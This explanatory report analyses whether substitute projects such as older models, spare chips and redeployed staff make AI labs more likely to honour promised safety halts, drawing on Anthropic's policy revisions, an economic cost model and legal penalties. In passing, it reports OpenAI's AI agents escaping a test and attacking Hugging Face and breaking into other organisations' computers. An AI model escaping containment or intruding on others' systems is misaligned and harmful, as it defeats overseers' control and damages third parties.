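# Whether substitute projects make AI labs more likely to honour safety-triggered halts

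## Safety-triggered halts and what the labs have promised

A safety-triggered halt is a stop to an AI model's training, internal use or release because a stated danger sign has appeared or required safeguards are missing. Several frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, have promised to make such halts in their frontier safety frameworks, which are published company policies that link dangerous capabilities to the safeguards each one requires. A lab has to keep this promise when it has just spent heavily on a model and wants to sell it. Whether it does may depend on what other work it can turn to. The question is whether having such work makes a halt more likely, and which kinds of work have that effect.

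Suppose a lab's testers find that its newly trained model can coach a novice through making a biological weapon, and the safeguards the lab promised for such a model are not ready. The lab is also selling last year's model to millions of customers and training two others, a small one for phones and one for weather forecasting. If customers who were waiting for the new model renew their subscriptions to the old one, and the idle engineers and chips speed up the phone model, the lab recovers part of what it loses by halting. The old model and the phone model are then substitute projects, because the halt makes them more valuable. The weather model is an independent project if it earns the same whether or not the new model ships. It brings in revenue but does not reduce the loss from halting. A coding assistant built on the new model is a dependent project, because it loses value when the new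 model is halted.

### Training, internal use and release

A lab can halt at three different points, with different consequences. A training halt stops the computation that produces a new model. The model is left unfinished or never begun, and a large amount of computing power suddenly sits idle, but the lab goes on selling its existing products. An internal-use halt bars staff from using a model that already exists for their own work, such as writing code or helping to build the next model. A release halt keeps the model from customers. The lab forgoes the sales, but unless it also restricts internal use, its researchers can keep using the model, and the lab may pull further ahead of its rivals while appearing to have paused.

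Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced three kinds of delay on 30 November 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei might extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January," Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. The company will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research into making models more capable. It has paused general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

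### If-then commitments

Most of the labs' promises take the form of if-then commitments. The developer promises that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and that it will delay release or development until they are. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea in 2023, explained it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. The trigger is the finding that requires a halt under the promise.

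Karnofsky's worked example is a model that can interactively advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The developer may release such a model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get that advice from it. The developer may store the model only where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because anyone who holds them can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. A developer that cannot provide both safeguards should not release the model or even keep it.

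Failures of the two safeguards call for different halts. A lab whose filters are too easy to trick can keep the model internal and withhold only the release. If a lab cannot protect its weights, they could be stolen before release, so the only safe course is not to have the model. Karnofsky therefore expects the commitment to mean a pause in development as soon as warning signs appear, before the model has fully reached the capability.

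It is hard to tell whether a model has reached the capability that would trigger a halt. The ideal test would compare how well novices could build and release a real weapon with and without the model's help. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers use easier substitutes, most often sets of questions about chemistry and biology. A poor score is decent evidence that a model is far from dangerous, but a good score is much weaker evidence that it is dangerous, because answering questions is easier than guiding someone through months of laboratory work. Some developers therefore treat a model as dangerous once tests suggest that it is close. These assessments depend heavily on the judgement of people whose employer would lose money from a halt.

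The format is attractive because people who disagree about when a dangerous capability will arrive can still sign up to it. Someone who expects it next year gets protection, and someone who thinks it will never arrive has agreed to little more than some testing. The same feature makes the promise easy for a lab to make, since the burden comes later, if at all.

By the time Karnofsky wrote, three labs had published detailed frameworks, and their halt clauses differed in firmness. OpenAI scored its models, with safeguards in place, from "low" to "critical" in four categories of risk. It would not release a model that scored "high" or above (a release halt), and would stop developing one that scored "critical" (a training halt). Better safeguards could end either halt by lowering the score. Anthropic committed to pausing deployment and development as needed to keep its safeguards ahead of its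 models. Google DeepMind kept the most discretion. If a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready, the company would put deployment or development on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise early-warning tests. It also decided case by case which safeguards a capability called for, whereas the other two had matched them in advance. An outsider could have checked OpenAI's compliance against a published score, but it is hard to see what would have counted as a breach of Google DeepMind's clause.

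### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), has the longest public record of revision. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the original of September 2023 as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The original sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the levels laboratories use for dangerous microbes. If a model outgrew the safeguards for its level, Anthropic would pause scaling or delay deployment until it had the next set in place.

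In the 2023 version, Anthropic also promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could support a pause in training, or a long delay between training and release. During the pause it would work on the missing safeguards, and its partners would keep access to their existing tier of models, which would have passed safety evaluations earlier. This is an early statement of the substitute idea. Customers who cannot have the new model keep paying for the old one, staff move to safety work, and the company has set money aside to cover the shortfall. Such preparation can make a promise credible, meaning that the lab will find it worthwhile to keep when the time comes and that others can see it will. The plan assumed that whatever had made the new model dangerous would not make the older tier unfit to sell.

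The planning clause has since disappeared. Versions 3.0 (February 2026) and 3.4 (July 2026) of the policy contain no commitment to prepare finances for a pause or to keep partners supplied during one. Anthropic's changelog describes version 2.0 at length, including a rework of what the company had called its "procedural commitments", but no entry mentions the clause, so readers cannot tell from it whether Anthropic cut the promise in 2024 or in 2026. The removal probably affects Anthropic's ability to pause less than it affects outsiders' ability to predict whether it would. A lab can keep selling older models during a halt without having promised to. But the 2023 clause gave investors and customers grounds to ask whether the budget had room for a pause, and they no longer have a written commitment to hold the company to.

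Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in October 2024, kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards but changed several of the triggers. Previously, a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own had automatically required stronger safeguards. In version 2.0 this ability became a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic also stopped naming its tests in advance and instead required its staff to make an affirmative case that a model was still well short of each threshold, which is stricter in principle but less definite in practice.

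Anthropic had to act on its promise in the spring of 2025, and it kept the promise without halting. It could not be certain whether its models had crossed the threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons, so in May it switched on the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. These include filters that screen users' questions and the model's answers. In the same month, Anthropic narrowed the security standard in version 2.2 of its policy so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Its reason was that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users tricking a released model, and that theft by a handful of employees added little to it. That may well be right, but a lab can avoid a halt by loosening the required safeguards as well as by building them, and outsiders will find it hard to tell the two apart when both happen within weeks.

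### What version 3.0 dropped

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy. In earlier versions it had promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) splits that promise into things the company plans to do regardless of its competitors and recommendations for the whole industry. The company's own plans include keeping up its ASL-3 protections, publishing a safety roadmap and reporting on its models' risks every three to six months. Anthropic wrote of the industry recommendations, which include the strong safeguards for the most dangerous capabilities, that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

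Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in the post that introduced the new version. First, the thresholds had turned out to be blurred. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could not confidently call them safe, but the results did not show that they were dangerous either. Slower laboratory trials finished only after more powerful models had arrived. Second, governments had moved slowly and cared more about competitiveness than about safety. Third, some of the safeguards at the higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. The post cites a report in which RAND, a research institute, judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic said it had rejected the option of defining the higher levels so loosely that it was sure to meet them, because this would be contrary to the spirit of the policy.

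In the policy itself, Anthropic also made an argument about substitutes. If one developer paused while others carried on, it wrote, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This is in tension with the 2023 clause, in which Anthropic pictured a paused lab that supported itself with its existing models and used the time to build safeguards. By 2026 it pictured a paused lab that could no longer compete. Either could be accurate, depending on how fast customers abandon an older model when a rival releases a better one, and on how much useful safety research a lab can do without the newest model to study. The argument is also much weaker for a lab that is well ahead, because no other lab could take its place.

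Anthropic seems to have accepted that last point, for it kept a promise of delay for the case in which it leads. Appendix A of the new policy has three scenarios:

- If Anthropic has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead."
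- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that strong argument, it will match or exceed their level of risk reduction, and will delay as needed to do so.
- If a single competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but will not necessarily delay.

The conditions are narrow. "Highly capable" refers only to models that could automate or dramatically speed up research, in practice AI research, so the promises to delay no longer cover Karnofsky's example. For models that could help with biological weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain certain protections but does not promise to halt. Both delay clauses also depend on knowledge of rivals' unreleased models, and Anthropic concedes in the appendix that it will often lack the information to say which scenario applies. Neither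 clause covers the case between the two, where a careless competitor is close behind, although a leading lab would expect to be in that situation most often.

### The version now in force

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July and still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December 2026. Appendix A is unchanged in substance. The main addition on halts came in April, in version 3.1, after readers had asked for clearer language. Under it, the company "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer, even where no scenario applies. Anthropic called this a clarification, since it had always been free to pause. That description is fair, but the sentence adds little because every company already has that freedom.

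The threshold for "highly capable" changed more. In February the test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two tests, and meeting either is enough. The first is met if the company's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is met if the company observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automated research and seems likely to speed progress up further.

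Doubling the rate means fitting two years' progress into one, and yearly gains multiply. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency in using it, a ninefold gain. At double the rate, one year would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The July revision also settled a disputed case. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools were keeping progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed, however much they contributed.

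On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. Its stock-market filing, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), bases the finding on "what we expect from future models" and on the overall rate of progress. The day before, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold by itself. Five days before the filing, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

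Under the kind of commitment Karnofsky described, such a finding would have immediately raised the question of whether the safeguards were in place and, if not, what had to stop. Under version 3.4, the finding brings other duties. Anthropic plans to log and monitor all its critical AI development, pursue ambitious security research, test its models' behaviour systematically and submit its risk reports to outside review. It must halt only if one of the scenarios in Appendix A also applies. The filing did not settle whether one did, and Anthropic told investors it was still "evaluating the implications". When the company announced its three delays at the end of the month, Amodei presented them as voluntary first steps toward the legislation he was proposing.

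## The cost of stopping and the cost of breaking the promise

Anthropic can end its voluntary delays whenever its managers think best. A promise to halt should take away some of that freedom, so that a lab stops even when its managers would rather continue. When a halt is triggered, managers will compare what the lab loses by stopping with what it loses by breaking the promise. Substitute projects can change the first loss and occasionally the second.

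### Why a sincere promise can fail

A lab may break a promise that it meant to keep when it made it. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is the best one to announce today but will not be the best one to carry out later, even though the planner's goals stay the same. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody build houses there, so it announces that it will not pay for dams and levees to protect anyone who does. If people believed this, they would not build. But once the houses are standing, the government does better to protect them than to let them flood. Builders can foresee this, so they build anyway, and the army's engineers then put up the levees.

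Kydland and Prescott trace the bad outcome in the example to an effect that the government leaves out of its later calculation, not to anyone's short-sightedness. People decide where to build partly based on what they expect the government to do. A government that could bind itself in advance would take that influence into account, but one that waits until the houses are built takes them as given and considers only what to do next. The two approaches lead to the same decision only if expectations did not affect what people built, or if what they built does not matter. The same reasoning explains why governments fix the length of patents in advance. Once an invention exists, the public gains if anyone may copy it, but if a government allowed this each time, people would soon invent less.

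Suppose an AI lab promises in January to halt if its next model proves dangerous. Because of the promise, worried researchers take jobs there, cautious customers sign contracts and legislators hold off on stricter laws. When the model proves dangerous in October, the lab already has these benefits and has paid for the training, but it has yet to sell the model. Halting cannot change what those people have already done. Even managers who made the promise sincerely may then find that the lab does better by releasing the model.

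Labs also learn things between January and October. Anthropic explained its retreat in February 2026 partly by facts it could not have been sure of in 2023, such as how blurred the capability thresholds would turn out to be. A lab should therefore bind itself tightly enough to guard against time inconsistency, but leave itself room to revise its commitment as it learns more. It could then use that room because it has learned something or because it no longer wants to keep the promise, and outsiders will struggle to tell which.

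In the lecture notes *Credible Commitments*, Slantchev (2014) distinguishes three ways to make a promise or threat credible: reducing one's own freedom of action, changing the future payoffs and manipulating risk. A lab could reduce its freedom by giving an outside body the power to block a release. Labs have mostly relied on changing the payoffs, by making the promise in public so that breaking it will damage their reputation. This works only if outsiders can tell what the lab promised and whether it complied. If the trigger is loosely worded, the lab can later use the wording as an excuse, and outsiders who foresee this will discount the promise from the start. A substitute project also changes the payoffs, by reducing what the lab loses when it keeps the promise.

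### When a lab will keep its promise

A lab that simply compares the two costs will honour the halt if

**L − qR ≤ P**

L is the loss from halting if the lab has no substitute project. It includes lost sales and customers who switch permanently to a rival. It excludes the money already spent on training, which is gone whether or not the lab halts. L grows with the length of the halt, which depends on how long the missing safeguards take to build.

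R is the part of L that a substitute recovers, counting only the extra income. If last year's model would have earned 6 billion dollars anyway and earns 8.5 billion because the new one is on hold, R is 2.5 billion. The letter q stands for the chance that the substitute is allowed to continue. This is not certain, because a danger from a shared training method could stop the old model too.

P is the expected cost of breaking the promise. Each penalty adds to P its size multiplied by the chance that the lab will suffer it. P also includes harm that the lab would want to avoid even without a penalty. If its leaders would be horrified to have helped cause an epidemic, P is large even if nobody could trace the epidemic to them.

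Suppose a lab has L = 4, R = 2.5 and P = 2, in billions of dollars. Without a substitute, halting costs 4 and breaking the promise costs 2, so the lab breaks it. With a substitute that is certain to continue, halting costs 4 − 2.5 = 1.5, so the lab halts. If the substitute has probability q of surviving the trigger, the lab halts when 4 − 2.5q ≤ 2, which means q must be at least 0.8. At q = 0.5, the expected cost of halting is 2.75, so the lab releases the model.

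Substitutes therefore change the lab's decision only for some halts. If L were below 2 billion, this lab would stop without one. If L were above 4.5 billion, it would carry on even if the substitute, worth 2.5 billion, were sure to continue, because the remaining loss would still exceed P.

The lab's decision also depends on when it learns whether the substitute can continue. If q is 0.6 and the managers must decide before they know, they break the promise, because 0.6 is below the threshold of 0.8. If they know first, they halt whenever the substitute has survived, which happens six times in ten. If q is 0.9, knowing first makes a halt less likely, because managers who would always have halted without the information now halt only nine times in ten. To predict a lab's behaviour, an outsider therefore needs to know how soon its testers will have checked the other models.

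### Other projects that do not recover the loss

If the same lab also has an independent project that earns 3 whether it halts or breaks its promise, the 3 cancels out of the comparison. A dependent project makes halting less attractive. If a coding assistant built on the new model would earn 1, the lab loses that too by halting, and L rises from 4 to 5. The lab would then need q to be at least 1.2, which is impossible for a probability. The table shows what the lab earns in each case, after subtracting the expected cost of breaking the promise.

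| Other work | If the lab halts | If it breaks the promise | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | Breaks it |
| Substitute, certain to continue | 2.5 | 2 | Halts |
| Substitute, even chance of continuing | 1.25 | 2 | Breaks it |
| Independent project earning 3 | 3 | 5 | Breaks it |
| Dependent project earning 1 | 0 | 3 | Breaks it |

The lab with the independent project is the richest in the table, but it still breaks its promise. A large company with many products can afford a halt more easily than a start-up can, but that doesn't give it a reason to halt. The number of projects is also a poor guide to whether a lab will halt, because five products built on one model make that model harder to stop unless the lab can switch them back to an older version.

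Independent projects might still affect the decision in ways the simple sum misses, most obviously by keeping the lab solvent. Suppose the lab's bills for computing power come to 4 this year and fall due well before any penalty for a broken promise. If it halts, its substitute brings in only 2.5, and the lab goes bankrupt and loses a further 6 in future profits. The cost of halting is then 1.5 + 6 = 7.5, far above P. With another 3 from an independent project, the lab can pay its bills, so the cost of halting falls back to 1.5 and it keeps its promise. This probably matters most for labs that depend on outside funding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors in September 2026. If a halt frightened such investors away, the damage could far exceed the lost sales.

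The people who decide whether to halt a model also have careers to think about, so their incentives may differ from the company's. An executive whose lab has only one important model may lose their job, or at least its importance, when that model is halted. In a company with other projects, the same executive can move to one of them. But this helps only if the person deciding could really make that move. The head of a language-model division gains little from the company having a thriving weather-forecasting division. Pressure from shareholders can make halting even harder on the person deciding. Basu reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would delay its stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests that Altman expected public shareholders to make such decisions harder.

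The share of the company at stake can also matter. A loss of 4 billion is 40 percent of a company worth 10 billion and 4 percent of one worth 100 billion. That difference would not matter to owners who count every dollar equally, but people who fear large losses out of proportion to their size would find the halt much easier to accept in the bigger company. Size can also raise P, because a company with other businesses has more customers to offend, and a regulator that sets fines as a percentage of total revenue can take some of what those businesses earn.

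### What breaking the promise costs now

Reputation has probably been the largest part of P so far. Williams and Freund argue in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's old pause commitment raised the reputational stakes of releasing a model without adequate safeguards, because a breach would have attracted public scrutiny and possibly regulators. Now that the commitment is gone, they expect a much weaker reaction if Anthropic publishes a report that calls the risk unacceptably high and releases the model anyway. But even while the commitment stood, they thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, which means they believed P was too small to meet the condition.

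One reason was an escape clause in a footnote. A lab that invokes such a clause can say that it has kept its word. The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. According to Williams and Freund, the second version allowed this if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many readers still took the promise as binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

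A lab can also rewrite the promise before the trigger fires. This has a cost too: Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in Anthropic's commitments after February 2026. But if rewriting the promise costs less than breaking it, the condition should use the lower figure. Suppose the invented lab could drop its promise at a cost of 1, while breaking it would cost 2. Halting costs at least 1.5 even with a substitute that is sure to continue, so the lab would drop the promise rather than halt. Williams and Freund nevertheless prefer an open change to a commitment that the company would not follow in practice. Their preference is reasonable, since outsiders at least know what the company has committed to, but each such change also shows other labs what it costs to withdraw a promise.

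Staff can also make a broken promise more damaging to the lab by protesting, leaving or talking to the press. They are well placed to notice a breach, especially when a lab internally uses a model it had promised to shelve. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic employees with regular clearance can read the risk reports without redactions and report suspected violations anonymously. Internal warnings do become public. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety warnings from inside the company months before its models broke into other organisations' computers. It is much harder to predict how many people would resign over a broken promise, and a lab that expects few resignations will give them little weight.

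Of the legal penalties, California's come closest to punishing the broken promise itself. SB 53, a state law in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Under the California Business and Professions Code's *§ 22757.15* (2025), a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Breaking a clear promise to halt is a violation if the promise is in the framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect the penalty.

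A fine of $1 million, even if it were certain, would raise the invented lab's P only from 2 to 2.001 and lower the required q only from 0.8 to 0.7996. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists amendments that cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, but even the higher figure would have lowered q only to 0.796. The law's protection of whistleblowers may have a larger effect, because it makes a breach more likely to become public. According to the law firm ZwillGen, developers may not stop covered employees from disclosing information if those employees have reasonable cause to believe that the company endangers the public or has broken the law. The amendments removed contractors from this protection.

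A prosecutor would also have to show that the developer had broken rules it wrote itself. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, that the wording was "ambiguous", and that it had tried to clarify the wording in the safety report published with the model (Fortune, 2026). Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has published a separate compliance framework to meet its legal duties. If only that document counts under SB 53, breaking a promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy may carry no fine.

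Breaking a promise to halt could cost a lab more under California's older laws than under SB 53. In November 2026 Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, sued OpenAI after its AI agents escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mission Local, citing the governor's own officials, reported that SB 53 had "failed to trigger" in that incident. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict controls while it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If a court accepts that a company can mislead the public by ignoring its own safety policies, the same argument could apply to a broken promise to halt, and SB 53's $1 million limit would not cap what the company owed.

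Four advocacy groups asked for more that month by suing to halt further development altogether, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants. Such an order would not depend on what any lab had promised, but a lab that expects one has less to gain by breaking its promise to stop.

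The European Union can impose much larger fines. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can restrict a model's access to the European market or fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a lab with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion. If the invented lab put the chance of such a fine at one in five, P would rise by 0.3 to 2.3, and the required q would fall from 0.8 to 0.68.

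The Commission enforces the Act's duties to assess and reduce serious risks, and a company's promise matters mainly as evidence of how it meant to meet them. A lab that released a model after its own testers had called for a halt would have trouble arguing that it had met those duties. A fine for breaking a promise to stop training is less likely, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market.

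New York's RAISE Act is another state law modelled on the labs' frameworks. It takes effect in January 2027, so it cannot punish a promise broken in 2026. Its fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones would change a lab's calculation as little as California's fines would.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 carries no legal penalty. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of oversight that six companies agreed to: internal controls on frontier models, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and an independent board committee. None of these requires a company to halt. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that the companies should police themselves. The accord could still raise P indirectly, because auditors and directors may notice a breach that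 outsiders would have missed. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies are to hire the auditors by 31 December, with dates for control standards and board reviews to follow in January. How much difference the auditors make will depend on whether they may publish what they find.

### Whether a cheap halt tells outsiders anything

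Critics could object that substitute projects make halts less informative. When a lab gives up 4 billion dollars to keep a promise, outsiders learn that it cares a great deal about safety or about keeping its word. They learn less if a substitute reduces the cost of the halt to 1.5 billion dollars.

Suppose two labs would each lose 4 by halting. The careful lab puts P, its loss from breaking the promise, at 5 because it fears the harm its model might do, and the careless lab puts P at 2. Without substitutes, only the careful lab halts, so outsiders can tell the two apart. If each lab has a substitute that is certain to recover 2.5, halting loses each only 1.5, and both halt. An outsider who thought a lab equally likely to be careful or careless would still think so after seeing it halt.

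A halt reveals less about a lab that has a substitute project, and that information has some value. Williams and Freund write that a pause by Anthropic would have been "a credible signal" that it took the risks seriously, and that it could have prompted action on the wider problem that no lab wants to slow down alone. If a lab loses little by halting, it may stop on weak evidence, and governments would have less reason to treat the halt as a warning. Outsiders would also learn little about how the lab would behave next time, when it might have no substitute project.

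However, outsiders may care more about the halt than the signal. In the example, substitutes raise the number of dangerous models that stay unreleased from one to two. Someone worried about biological weapons should prefer that to knowing which of the two companies had the better motives. Outsiders also don't need to trust the careless lab's motives to predict its halt, if they can see what the substitute is worth and whether it can continue. And they can still learn something from a release. A lab that releases a dangerous model when halting would have cost it 4 shows only that it puts P below 4. If halting would have cost it 1.5, the release shows that it puts P below 1.5, which reflects worse on the lab.

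## What a lab can recover by moving to other work

A lab that halts a model still has its chips, its staff, its older products and, for a while, its position among rivals. In the condition L − qR ≤ P, R depends on how much these are worth in other uses. Chips hold their value while computing power is scarce, but a lead over rivals disappears if the rivals keep developing their models.

In management research, "redeployment" means moving a company's staff, equipment or money from one project to another. Marvin Lieberman, Gwendolyn Lee and Timothy Folta argued in *Entry, Exit, and the Potential for Resource Redeployment* (2017) that a company can leave a market more cheaply if its other businesses can use what it had invested there. This works best between related businesses, where skills and equipment carry over. Such a company should be quicker to leave a disappointing market, and quicker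 to enter a new one, because a mistake costs it less.

By this reasoning, a lab that builds several similar models should lose fairly little by halting one, since the same engineers and chips can work on the others. It also has less reason to avoid starting a model that might prove dangerous. The comparison with ordinary companies is limited, though, because companies usually leave a market after disappointing results, whereas a dangerous model may be the most valuable thing the lab has ever made. In that case, the other work recovers a smaller part of the loss.

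### Computing power

Labs use chips for preliminary experiments, for the final training runs that produce the models they release, and for inference, which means running finished models for customers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's computing power, used press reports of documents shown to investors to estimate what OpenAI spent on computing in 2024. It estimated about $5 billion for research and development and $1.8 billion for inference. Only about a tenth of the research and development money went on final training runs, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). That is roughly 7 percent of everything OpenAI spent on computing that year.

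Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies that had published their accounts before listing on the stock market. Final runs took 12.3 percent of research computing at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. These estimates have wide error bars. OpenAI has since shifted a larger share of its computing to serving customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's 2025 computing was split roughly evenly between research and inference.

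On the day a lab halted a run, it would need to find work for more chips than the yearly share suggests. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for three to five and a half months, probably starting in May 2024. OpenAI's fleet grew that year from the equivalent of about 103,000 H100s to 386,000. If OpenAI had about 200,000 in the middle of the year, this run occupied between a fifth and a half of them. A halt that also covered the experiments for later models would free far more.

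In 2026 a lab could easily have found another use for chips idled by a halt. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in the spring that the price of renting an H100 had risen by 40 percent. According to the investor Tunguz, Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips rented for $4.08 an hour, up from $2.75 two months earlier. Tunguz also quoted OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, on the "very tough trades" the company was making over projects it lacked the computing power to pursue. A lab in that position has other projects ready for the idle chips. It recovers the value of the best one, which is presumably less than the halted model's, since the lab put the model first.

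The chips could also serve customers. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* notes that when Anthropic runs short of capacity, it must limit usage, delay new customers or buy scarcer computing power elsewhere. Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) reports from the company's prospectus that Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026 against $5.6 billion in computing costs, or about two dollars of revenue for each dollar of computing. But this is an average, and additional chips earn as much only if customers are waiting to use the models the lab is still allowed to sell.

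A lab has a strong reason to find such uses, because it often has to pay for the chips anyway. Tully counts $630 billion in Anthropic's main computing contracts, of which 70 percent is non-cancellable. The non-cancellable payments do not belong in L, because the lab owes them whether or not it halts. They do make a long halt more likely to leave the lab short of money, though Anthropic held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments when it filed.

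A halted lab could also rent out its computing capacity. SpaceX, which develops its own AI models, rents some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for capacity in two groups of data centres, according to SpaceX's prospectus, as cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. A halted lab could earn large sums this way, but its most likely tenants are its rivals, who would use the chips to overtake it. OpenAI and Anthropic also own very little of the hardware they use, so they would probably need their suppliers' consent to rent it out.

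The value of idle chips depends on how many labs halt at once. One lab's spare capacity would barely affect rental prices, but if all the leading labs stopped their largest runs in the same month, prices would probably fall. Some preparation helps in either case. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), repeat earlier researchers' recommendation that labs plan in advance which projects would use vacant computing capacity and avoid promising particular release dates.

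### Staff

Researchers can refuse a new assignment or leave. The forum post *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, written after OpenAI's board briefly dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, explains why this could deter a lab from halting. A halt would most affect the people who make frontier models more capable. They tend to have high status and long-standing connections in the company, so they can rally colleagues against a decision they dislike. OpenAI's staff had just shown how effective a threat to leave together could be. These researchers also know a great deal that a rival would pay for.

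A lab that expected to lose its researchers during a halt would have a strong reason not to halt, and labs that did halt would keep losing people to labs that did not. The public would also be worse off, because researchers who moved to a rival would help it reach the same dangerous capabilities sooner, adding another lab that might fail to stop.

The post recommends several preparations:

- The lab should warn staff early. It could run an internal prediction market on whether a halt is coming, and send out a notice if one looks likely within a year.
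- It should keep an up-to-date plan for reorganising, so that few people are left without a job to do.
- Unhappy employees should be able to take paid leave, for several years if necessary.
- Managers should build a culture in which people admire colleagues who make small sacrifices for safety.

One commenter thought the post had missed a bigger problem with how labs pay staff. Part of the pay is in shares, which lose much of their value if the company stops making its models more capable, so an engineer whose savings are mostly in those shares has a personal reason to oppose a halt. The commenter proposed paying people mainly in money that would keep its value, and a reply suggested that labs buy back shares they had already handed out. These changes would remove one reason to resist a halt, but they could also make it easier for staff to leave. Shares that employees receive only if they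 stay for several years give them a reason to stay, unless the halt has made the shares worthless.

Another proposal was to give every employee a "pause role" alongside their normal one, a research project or team they would join if the lab halted. The commenter who suggested it acknowledged that the work that needs doing depends on what caused the halt. If the lab's weights are too easy to steal, it needs security engineers, and a plan that sends everyone to study deceptive models will not help much.

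The same commenter doubted that a large company could change direction within days or weeks. There were few examples, and in the best known, the start of the Covid pandemic, companies would have lost much of their profit by carrying on as before. A lab that was unsure whether it needed to halt would find it harder to rally people. Others disagreed. One replied that software companies often move staff between very different teams, and that most of a lab's employees would hardly notice the change. Engineers can keep servers running or clean data for any project. Only a fairly small number of researchers would need new projects, and good researchers probably have ideas for safety work already.

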